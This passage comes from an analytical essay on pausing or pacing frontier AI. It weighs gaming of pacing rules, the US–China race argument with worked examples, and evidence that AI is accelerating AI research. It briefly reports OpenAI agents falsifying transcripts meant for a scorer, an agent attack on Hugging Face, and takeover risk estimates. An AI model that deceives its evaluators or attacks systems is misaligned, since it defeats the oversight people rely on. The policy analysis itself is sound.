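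Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors have to do so too. He thinks someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. This follows if Anthropic's own work is the main danger, but the longer wait might gain very little if another company would soon reach the same capabilities with less care.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticizes the strategy behind the delays. Amodei defends Anthropic's position at the frontier as a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because other companies want to attract the same staff and customers. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in it. Amodei says this works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also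 accelerates the field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this recruiting practice but doubts it justifies the race. He thinks the standards at Anthropic's "top" are still "woefully inadequate", so raising other companies to those standards does little to make up for pulling the companies toward superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes that a company can also raise standards from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for being first.

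Mowshowitz's deeper complaint is that Amodei assumes what he needs to prove when he writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz grants that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But that doesn't mean careful management will be enough for a superintelligence if nobody knows how to align one.

Amodei's best reply is in his first essay, where he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Slower progress would give researchers time to learn from them. But this reply also supports stopping, because if researchers can still learn so much from current models, they could study them for years before anyone needs to build stronger ones.

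The disagreement is not mainly about dates. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in November that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, the same interval Amodei gave in September for a takeover of the internet. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right about the danger, a delay of one to four months would be far too short, unless a safety breakthrough happened in that time. Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. He then wants the United States to try to negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume research only if the talks fail, as slowly as it safely can.

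### Three ways to pace and how to game them

The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sympathetic to pacing than to a pause. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position, whereas pacing lets a government adjust the speed of progress to what its institutions can handle. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. He expects politicians to attempt it soon and, if they have no well-designed method by then, to use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or two.

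Leicht distinguishes three mechanisms for slowing AI. Input limits restrict the resources for AI development, above all computing power. Safety gates require a company to meet a safety standard before it continues. Speed limits cap how much progress can happen in a given period. Amodei's waiting period is a speed limit, and his capability thresholds are safety gates. Leicht thinks lasting success requires all three in sequence.

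**Input limits** appeal to companies because computing power is easy to measure. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move some of its chips from research to serving customers. But Leicht thinks such limits are fairly easy to game. The same chips can run experiments or serve customers, so a company could label research as customer use, for instance by counting its own researchers' coding agents as ordinary product use. It could also move experiments to a partner's data center.

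Even an honest company would gradually outgrow a fixed limit. MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given training result to a third each year. If research followed the same trend, better methods would make up for a halved research budget in less than eight months. Fewer experiments would probably slow the discovery of those methods, so it would take longer, but regulators would still have to keep tightening the limit.

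**Safety gates** depend on a judgment that a model is safe enough. A company could choose tests it expects to pass, train a model on similar tasks, or keep the model's measured abilities just under the threshold that triggers the requirement. The model may also mislead the testers. In July the OpenAI agents looked for ways to falsify the transcripts they expected a scorer to read, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because people know so little about assessing these risks. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, because the alternative is to trust the company. His group prefers to slow progress by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research.

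**Speed limits** require a measure of how much a model improves on earlier ones, though not a judgment of whether it is safe. Amodei's wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them significant alone, or by using a model for research shortly before its training officially ends. It could also stretch the exception for safety work, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

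A numerical measure would help, but companies could work around that too. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Training after pretraining can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a speed limit based on perplexity alone would not restrict those gains.

An inspector who saw only a company's published figures would catch few of these tricks, but an evaluator working in its offices, who could see which model was running which experiments, would catch more. This is the best argument for making embedded evaluators the first step, and it means that pacing depends heavily on how independent they are.

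### Who should watch the companies

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that they would be independent at all. Writing five days after the first essay, he accepted that Amodei's concern was sincere but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf objected that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, largely by imposing its existing practices on its competitors.

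Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expected that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money would eventually apply for a job there. He thought the evaluators would probably end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check its client Enron before Enron collapsed.

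The point about pay is hard to answer, and a legal mandate alone wouldn't fix the problem, since regulators also lose staff to the companies they regulate. There is some evidence on the other side. METR, the evaluator that Amodei named, says it took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. In November it also published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and an evaluator captured by Anthropic would probably have published something more reassuring. But METR's access still depends on the company's consent.

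Karpf was less fair in describing Amodei's plan as a request to trust the industry to regulate itself. Even in the first essay, Amodei wanted governments to require other companies to accept evaluators. Part 2 comes much closer to what Karpf wants, proposing licensed testers and a government power to block models. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, despite his low opinion of the overall strategy.

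It is less clear whether the waiting period would favor Anthropic. A rule that slows every frontier company equally would tend to preserve their current order, which benefits the leader, but the company with the best model also loses the most when it can't use that model for research. The proposal has no legal force yet. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, so Anthropic can end it at any time, and no other company has to adopt one.

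## The reply that a pause hands rivals the lead

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states could build powerful AI while democracies wait. Most people who make this argument are thinking of China, whose AI companies are closest behind the leading American ones.

Short timelines make the argument stronger. A country that loses six months in a fifty-year competition has plenty of time to recover. But if AI able to automate AI research is a year away, a six-month delay could decide which country builds it first. If that country then improves its AI faster than everyone else, the others might never catch up. So the people who most want a pause, because they expect AGI soon, also have the most reason to fear pausing alone.

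### How a lead could become domination

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military controlled it and no one else had anything comparable, he thinks other countries would be about as outmatched as mice fighting humans. Authoritarian rulers could also use it against their own people without relying, as they do now, on humans who sometimes refuse orders.

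This fear had already influenced American policy. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

The reply is weakest where it assumes that better AI models would give a country power over others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. If the answer is that superintelligence would be powerful enough to outweigh them all, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

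A lead in AI brings domination only if the AI is strong enough to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state and still obeys its owners. Such AI may be possible, but someone who thinks superintelligence is very hard to control should expect AI to meet both conditions only briefly, if ever.

### Schmidt, Amodei and Trump

About two weeks after the 2023 open letter, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a six-month pause because it "will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The Future of Life Institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but it had no estimate of how far China was from the frontier.

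Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since found that from 2023 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four months to fourteen. If Chinese companies had kept their speed, a six-month pause would have erased most of the average lead and lasted longer than the smallest one. Schmidt's worry was therefore reasonable even for a short pause, if Chinese progress did not depend on American progress.

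In January 2026, Amodei applied the objection to substantial slowdowns as well as to stopping AI, and called the idea of either "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop when the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. He favored only a slight moderation in the pace of development, which democracies would make possible by denying China chips and chipmaking equipment. By September he had changed his mind and wanted companies to slow down, but his view of China was the same, and he presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead.

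President Trump rejected even that. The day after Amodei's September essay, a reporter at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Schmidt and Amodei had weighed the lead against the danger, but Trump suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. He did not explain how being first would make a system easier to control.

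American politicians and lobbyists also use the argument against measures much milder than a pause. Lawfare quotes the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", and a trade group's claim that blocking state AI laws for ten years was important to the race. The argument is weak against ordinary rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the usual safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. A pause is different because it stops the leader's progress altogether.

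### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that one country is nine months ahead, meaning that its rival would need nine months at its usual speed to reach the leader's present level. The leader then stops improving its models for six months. Let v be the rival's speed during the pause, as a fraction of its usual speed. When the pause ends, the remaining lead in months is

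9 − 6v

| What the rival does | v | Remaining lead | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 1 | 3 months | The rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's |
| Slows down, because it had been copying the leader | 0.5 | 6 months | Half of the rival's speed came from copying |
| Pauses too | 0 | 9 months | Both countries keep to the agreement |

If the rival speeds up by half, for instance by hiring the leader's idle researchers, v is 1.5 and the lead disappears.

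The figure of one half for copying is in line with an estimate by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*. They put the American lead at about four to eight months, but think China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A country that needs twelve months to close a six-month gap is moving at half speed. Chinese companies make much of their progress by using algorithms that Americans discovered and by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

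A short pause might still shrink the lead more than the second row suggests. The rival could keep copying the leader's existing models during the pause, so its progress might stay close to normal speed at first and slow only as it caught up and ran out of things to copy. Copying helps a rival catch up more than it helps it overtake, so if the rival relies on copying, the leader is better protected against losing first place than against losing most of its lead.

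The starting lead matters as much as the rival's speed. If the lead starts at seven months, Epoch AI's average, instead of nine, the three results are one, four and seven months. If it starts at four months, a rival that keeps its speed ends up two months ahead.

All of this assumes that the leader's progress stops. If a company delays a large training run but continues its research, as Anthropic is doing, it loses much less of its lead but also gains very little time. Anyone who wants a unilateral pause to gain a lot of time has to accept that the company could lose much of its lead.

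### How far behind are the Chinese companies?

The seven-month average covers the period up to about the end of 2025, and the gap has probably narrowed since. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so this is also a rough measure of how far behind China is. Four months is the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range.

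Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Chinese models were 6% behind in performance in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, though the Bloomberg figures were already falling. The larger problem is that nobody can convert a percentage into months. Two models that both do well on a test will have close scores even if one is much better at harder work.

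The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the best-known of these challengers, Kimi K3, on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those results are impressive, but K3 has not caught up, because it failed to beat its strongest competitor on about two-thirds of the tests its own maker published. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased for a time, so public comparisons may understate their lead.

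The gap in computing power is far larger. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, according to research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The same newsletter cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, so some chips get past American export controls, though probably not enough to close a gap this wide.

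Whether rival companies would keep advancing during an American pause depends on how they stay only months behind with perhaps a tenth of the computing power. If they mainly copy, they would slow down once the Americans stopped, and the second row of the table is closer to the truth. If they mainly rely on more efficient research, as the Bloomberg analysts partly think, they would keep going, and the first row is closer. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

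The United States would still have its chip advantage after a pause, so it could make up some of the lost ground. How reassuring that is depends heavily on the forecast, because the advantage would help much less if the rival might build decisive AI during the pause or just after than if such AI is several years away.

Because of open-weight models, an American pause could help rivals besides the Chinese government. If open-weight developers kept their present speed while the closed companies paused for six months, anyone in the world could download a model better than the paused ones.

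### Would China agree to slow down?

China's official response to the September proposals was hostile. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that on 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) adds that Beijing traced the calls for a slowdown to a "Cold War playbook". The accusation is that Americans invoke a common danger to hold a competitor back.

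Amodei's essay warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and promised that pacing would not cost the United States its own lead. He also still opposed selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could easily read this as a request that China stay behind the United States.

Experts Forlini interviewed made the same point more bluntly. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called the essay "self-serving editorializing" and noted that it appeared while the gap was shrinking. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Xi Jinping regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and doesn't need American permission to speed up or slow down.

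The charge is wrong about American policy, because Trump had rejected the slowdown before Guo spoke, but it is partly right about what some American companies want. Still, people can have selfish reasons for pointing out a real danger, and agents did attack Hugging Face in July, whatever anyone's motives for warning about them.

China has its own proposals for governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should stay under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. It opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Neither proposal includes a pause. Both leave room for safety rules, but American chip controls are the kind of measure that the 2023 text opposes. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake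 War* (2026) describes China as supporting cooperation but refusing to treat AI governance as a contest that others must stop China from winning.

The two governments had some room for talks. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" about the safety of frontier models. But Triolo thought any agreement was a long way off, because the governments had not even settled which models to test or how. Chen expected them to discuss the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, which neither government wants. Trump and Xi's meeting later that month led to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

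Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think that China will never accept a deal that fixes it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they recommend that the United States seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. A threat might make continued racing less attractive to China, but it would also fit the Cold War story, so the United States would probably have to offer China something it wants too.

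China's refusal is a little odd if the rival-lead argument is right. If a lead of a few months decides everything, the country in second place is on course to lose everything, and a joint pause would at least stop the leader from extending its lead. A Chinese government that believed this should be eager to negotiate. Perhaps it doesn't think decisive AI is near, or it expects to catch up before then. It may also doubt that the Americans would stop. An American government trying to change China's mind would need to know which of these is the main obstacle.

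Trump's refusal is odd because he wants to keep the American lead, and in the worked example a joint pause preserves all nine months of it. His stated objection applies only to a pause that China doesn't join.

### Nobody wins a race to an uncontrollable system

The oldest reply to the rival-lead argument came from the Future of Life Institute in 2023. The institute said that if nobody can control the system, it doesn't matter who builds it first.

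The reply is correct if loss of control is certain. If it is only possible, a government has to compare two dangers. Let r be the amount by which a pause reduces the chance of losing control of AI, and q the amount by which it raises the chance that a rival gains a decisive lead. Let b be how bad the rival's victory would be compared with losing control, so that b is 1 if the two are equally bad. Leaving aside other costs, the pause is worth it if

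r > qb

Lifland and colleagues give an example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, while careful regulation lowers this to around 40% and still keeps the United States ahead of China. A pause that lowered the risk by the same amount, about 35 percentage points, would be justified even if it raised the chance of an equally disastrous Chinese victory by 30 points. Someone who thinks a pause would only lower the risk from 10% to 8% could accept a rise of less than 2 points. People who disagree about whether the United States should pause alone may therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, even if they mostly argue about China.

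A unilateral pause reduces the chance of losing control only if the rival doesn't build the same uncontrollable system a few months later. So the reply supports a joint pause much better than a unilateral one. It also gives both governments the same reason to want a deal, since neither gains from a catastrophe the other causes.

*Please don't win the AI race* concludes that pushing to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay under control. It imagines the positions reversed, so that China's public models seem about six months ahead and American spies can't tell how large the real lead is. An American president in that position would presumably consider sabotage, or worse, before the lead became permanent. A Chinese leader who took the rival-lead argument seriously would consider the same actions against the United States.

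### Spending a lead on caution

A country with a large enough lead can slow down for a while and stay ahead. Amodei proposed in January that democracies use chip controls to create a buffer and then "spend" it on building AI more carefully. Anthropic has since argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped companies from evading chip controls and distilling American models. A country that paused for six months with a 24-month lead would still be at least 18 months ahead, as long as its rival did not speed up.

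Lifland and colleagues make a similar case based on today's smaller lead. They think a year of breathing room would reduce the risk substantially if the United States used it well, and that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The government would need to know how far behind China is, but Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. If it misjudged a four-month lead by three months, it could discover the mistake too late.

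Poor security makes the lead less valuable than it looks. Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies can't yet keep their models safe from foreign spies, so China might obtain a superhuman AI right after an American company built it. In that case the United States would have raced for a lead of a few weeks. A company that slowed its research while improving its security at full speed might even be further ahead when the lead matters.

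A buffer of a year or two is still too short for those who, like Lifland, think safety will take many years. He wants the United States to pause before it negotiates, partly to show China that it is serious. In the worked example, three months of failed talks would use up at most three of the nine months, unless the rival sped up. That is a considerable loss, but much smaller than the loss from an open-ended pause that nobody else joins.

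These two strategies conflict. Chip controls increase the lead that a country can use to pause, but they also strengthen China's suspicion that talk of safety is a way to keep it behind. A government that expects a year of caution to be enough can accept that. One that thinks it needs ten years probably has to offer China a concession on chips.

A joint pause avoids losing the lead altogether, and as Astral Codex Ten points out, it is what most advocates want. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, accepts that one country's slowdown doesn't work and looks at how two countries could check on each other. If they can't check on each other, a country that keeps its promise could be in the first row of the table while believing it is in the third.

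### The same argument between companies

AI companies in the same country use this argument about one another. Amodei wrote in January that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Coxon said that Anthropic's staff kept racing because they believed no competitor would be as careful, and many Americans talk about China the same way.

Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race among American companies while asking for it to slow down. The company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was about to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A company in that position has a lot to lose by pausing alone.

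But a government can make all the companies in its country slow down at once. The fear of losing the lead to another American company is therefore a reason for a law. Amodei himself says that a common legal framework should handle the race between companies in democracies. No government has that power over both the United States and China, so they would have to create and enforce their own agreement.

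Without a law, the United States can't easily use its lead over China to slow down, even if its leaders want to. The leading American company may be many months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it pauses for six months on its own, that competitor overtakes it, and the country has barely slowed down.

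## The reply that the decisive moment has passed

A secure lead is no use if the danger that a pause should prevent has already arrived. Some people think it has, so that even a pause that everyone obeyed would now gain nothing. (Whether governments still have time to build enforcement is a separate question.)

This reply combines four claims. The first is that dangerous AI already exists. The second is that AI now does so much AI research that stopping large training runs would no longer stop progress. The third is that the shock that would make politicians act will come only after humans have lost control. The fourth is that superintelligence is inevitable. Many people who make the first three claims don't conclude that a pause is pointless, and some want one immediately.

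### Dangerous models already exist

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger rating in its safety framework. Bilge (2026) points out in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that about a week later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that decides whether a model has reached such a level. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which treats such news as a reason for a ban, not as proof that a ban would come too late.

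Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, come closer to the skeptical conclusion. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on restricting access to them. They have a point about models that anyone can download, because users can alter these models for malicious purposes (Geo News, *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?*, 2026) and nobody can recall the copies.

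But a pause on training prevents only the next models, so its value depends on how much more dangerous those would be. In spring 2026, Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos because it was too good at finding software flaws, according to Scientific American. Leicht worries that an equally capable open-weight model will come out while defenders of computer systems are still dealing with Mythos. A pause that covered open-weight developers would give defenders more time to fix the flaws.

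Some evidence also suggests that the worst danger had not arrived by the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low.

### AI already helps to build AI

Sam Altman said in 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and in January 2026 Jan Leike, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, said that "the recursive self-improvement process has begun" at Anthropic, where he now works. The news site Common Dreams quotes both. By July Altman was saying "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) adds that humans still select the research goals. Neither man was saying that a pause had become useless, and in September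 Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down.

The argument against a pause is that a company can keep improving its methods while its big training runs are on hold. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining gains only two or three days, which supports this argument. The argument is a good objection to a pause on large training runs alone, but not to one that also limits research.

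Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a limit. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check. The audit would also cover AIs that do research, since they run on chips. A cap would then restrict the share of chip use that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and gives most of the difference to serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

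AI self-improvement also still happens in cycles. The technology site Stuff observes that each cycle takes months or years, because training is slow and humans have to approve it. A company could withhold its approval for any cycle.

If AI-driven research has begun, that is also a reason to hurry. If progress is now twice as fast, a government that waits three months allows as much progress as six months used to bring. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, so they proposed a global agreement to temporarily pause frontier development, or at least slow it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Aguirre's Future of Life Institute responded that "we are approaching a runaway to superintelligence" and recalled that nobody had heeded its call in 2023.

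### A warning that comes too late

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim precision. He chose the number to show how many basic questions about AI remain open. He doesn't expect researchers to settle them before it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause now.

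His conclusion follows if he is right about the timing. People who wait for proof that only a catastrophe can supply will always act too late, and Miotti likewise wants governments to act before another warning shot. But people could have made the same argument in 2023, and some did, so it needs an estimate of how near the danger is. Irving says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and ten years would leave time for much more research before acting.

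Skeptics use the same claim to predict that no pause will happen, because politicians move only after a shock. That may be true, but it doesn't mean a pause would do no good. The attack on Hugging Face in July also counts against the prediction. It shocked many people while humans were still in control, and within weeks company leaders who had opposed slowing down were calling for a slowdown. Relying on another shock would be unwise, because the next one might be much harder to survive.

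### It will happen anyway

Few people argue in detail that superintelligence is inevitable, but many assume it. Amodei came close to this view in January when he said that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would. The fatalism that Coxon described is also close to it. When Anthropic proposed a pause in June, someone told Scientific American that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, although he didn't commit to anything.

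*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats restraint as something people can get better at. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, lists "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, alongside progress in safety methods and in evaluating risks. On this view, anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable is predicting that this ability will stay weak. A company that accepts the prediction has no reason to hold back, which can help make the prediction true.

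People can also expect the worst and still think they have a choice. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes "We are running out of time" and, a few lines later, "We could stop the labs." Even if someone is bound to build superintelligence eventually, the date matters, because safety researchers would have four more years if it arrived in 2032 instead of 2028.

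### When being late makes a pause useless

A late pause is useless if a single sharp threshold separates safety from disaster and the world has already crossed it. But if the danger builds up month by month, a late pause still helps, though less than an early one would have.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that safety methods will be ready in 24 months. Until then, each month of full-speed development carries a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. During a pause, the models that already exist still carry a 0.5% chance each month. If the pause starts after k months and lasts until the methods are ready, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

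0.98^k × 0.995^(24 − k)

The table compares this with a world that is safe for nine months, after which catastrophe is certain unless a pause has already begun.

| Pause starts | Chance of catastrophe if risk accumulates | Chance of catastrophe with one threshold at nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 11% | 0% |
| After 6 months | 19% | 0% |
| After 12 months | 26% | 100% |
| After 18 months | 33% | 100% |
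| Never | 38% | 100% |

If risk accumulates over time, a pause that starts a year late still cuts it from 38% to 26%. The calculation assumes that people use the pause to finish the safety work. If they don't, the pause mostly postpones the risk.

Someone who believes in a single threshold should also be unsure which side of it the world is on. Let q be the probability that the threshold has passed, B the benefit of a pause if it hasn't, and C the cost of pausing. A pause is then worthwhile if

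(1 − q)B > C

For someone who is 80% confident that the moment has passed, a pause still makes sense if its benefit, should it come in time, would be more than five times as large as its drawbacks. People who think a pause might prevent human extinction will readily accept that it meets this condition, while those who expect a smaller benefit may not.

Advocates of a pause are partly responsible for the idea of a single threshold. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) described AIs as "inching ever-closer to a critical threshold", with great risks beyond it. This conveys urgency, but it also lets opponents reply that we have already crossed the threshold. Some steps are irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download. But there are many such steps, and taking one doesn't make it pointless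 to avoid the others.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

If there is a decisive moment, it is most likely the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development. The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

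They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The old rate may also have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's models now do so well on many benchmarks that their scores have little room to rise.

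Faster progress doesn't show that AI is the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Taken literally, that means progress is 1.9 times the old rate and would be about 1.2 times without AI's help. The evaluators also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

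Outsiders can't check the most important part of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which is close to what Larsen and Dean want an auditor to verify. The study therefore provides good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, weaker evidence that it doubled its pace, and a well-informed guess about the cause.

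### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks the result is more dramatic than it sounds. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

AI capabilities improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units a year to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast.

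Finding better methods takes both labor and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that the two are about equally important:

M = √(L × K)

Here M is the rate at which methods improve, L is research labor and K is the computing power for experiments. If K stays the same, tripling M requires nine times as much labor. Working faster also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra estimates that roughly ten times as much labor is needed and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

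Thomas Kwa, writing about Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, explains why such figures can mislead. If AI doesn't speed up the work researchers do besides coding, that work limits how much faster they can go overall. Someone who used to spend half the day coding can at most double their output, no matter how fast the coding gets. For a tenfold speed-up, no more than a tenth of a researcher's former workload can still take as long as it used to. Cotra accepts this and describes the effect as if researchers now thought, read and typed ten times faster, which is a lot to infer from benchmark scores. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his model, so even the evaluators haven't settled the question.

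Cotra also writes that if the speed-up compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If Cotra is right, very little time is left to start a pause. But her argument is about what happens next, so it doesn't show that the decisive moment has passed.

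### Time horizons and judgment

Kinniment and colleagues studied public models instead of one company's internal data. They found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. That is very fast, but a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth and doesn't show that progress is accelerating. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the earlier plot had a doubling time of four months. If progress had since doubled in speed, the new figure might be closer to two months. The tasks and models differ from those in the Anthropic study, so both results can be right, but the time horizons are much weaker evidence of a recent acceleration.

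They also can't show what caused the progress, or how well it extends to work that can't be scored automatically. Training by reward is less effective for such work. When choosing a new research direction, for instance, success is hard to define and slow to appear.

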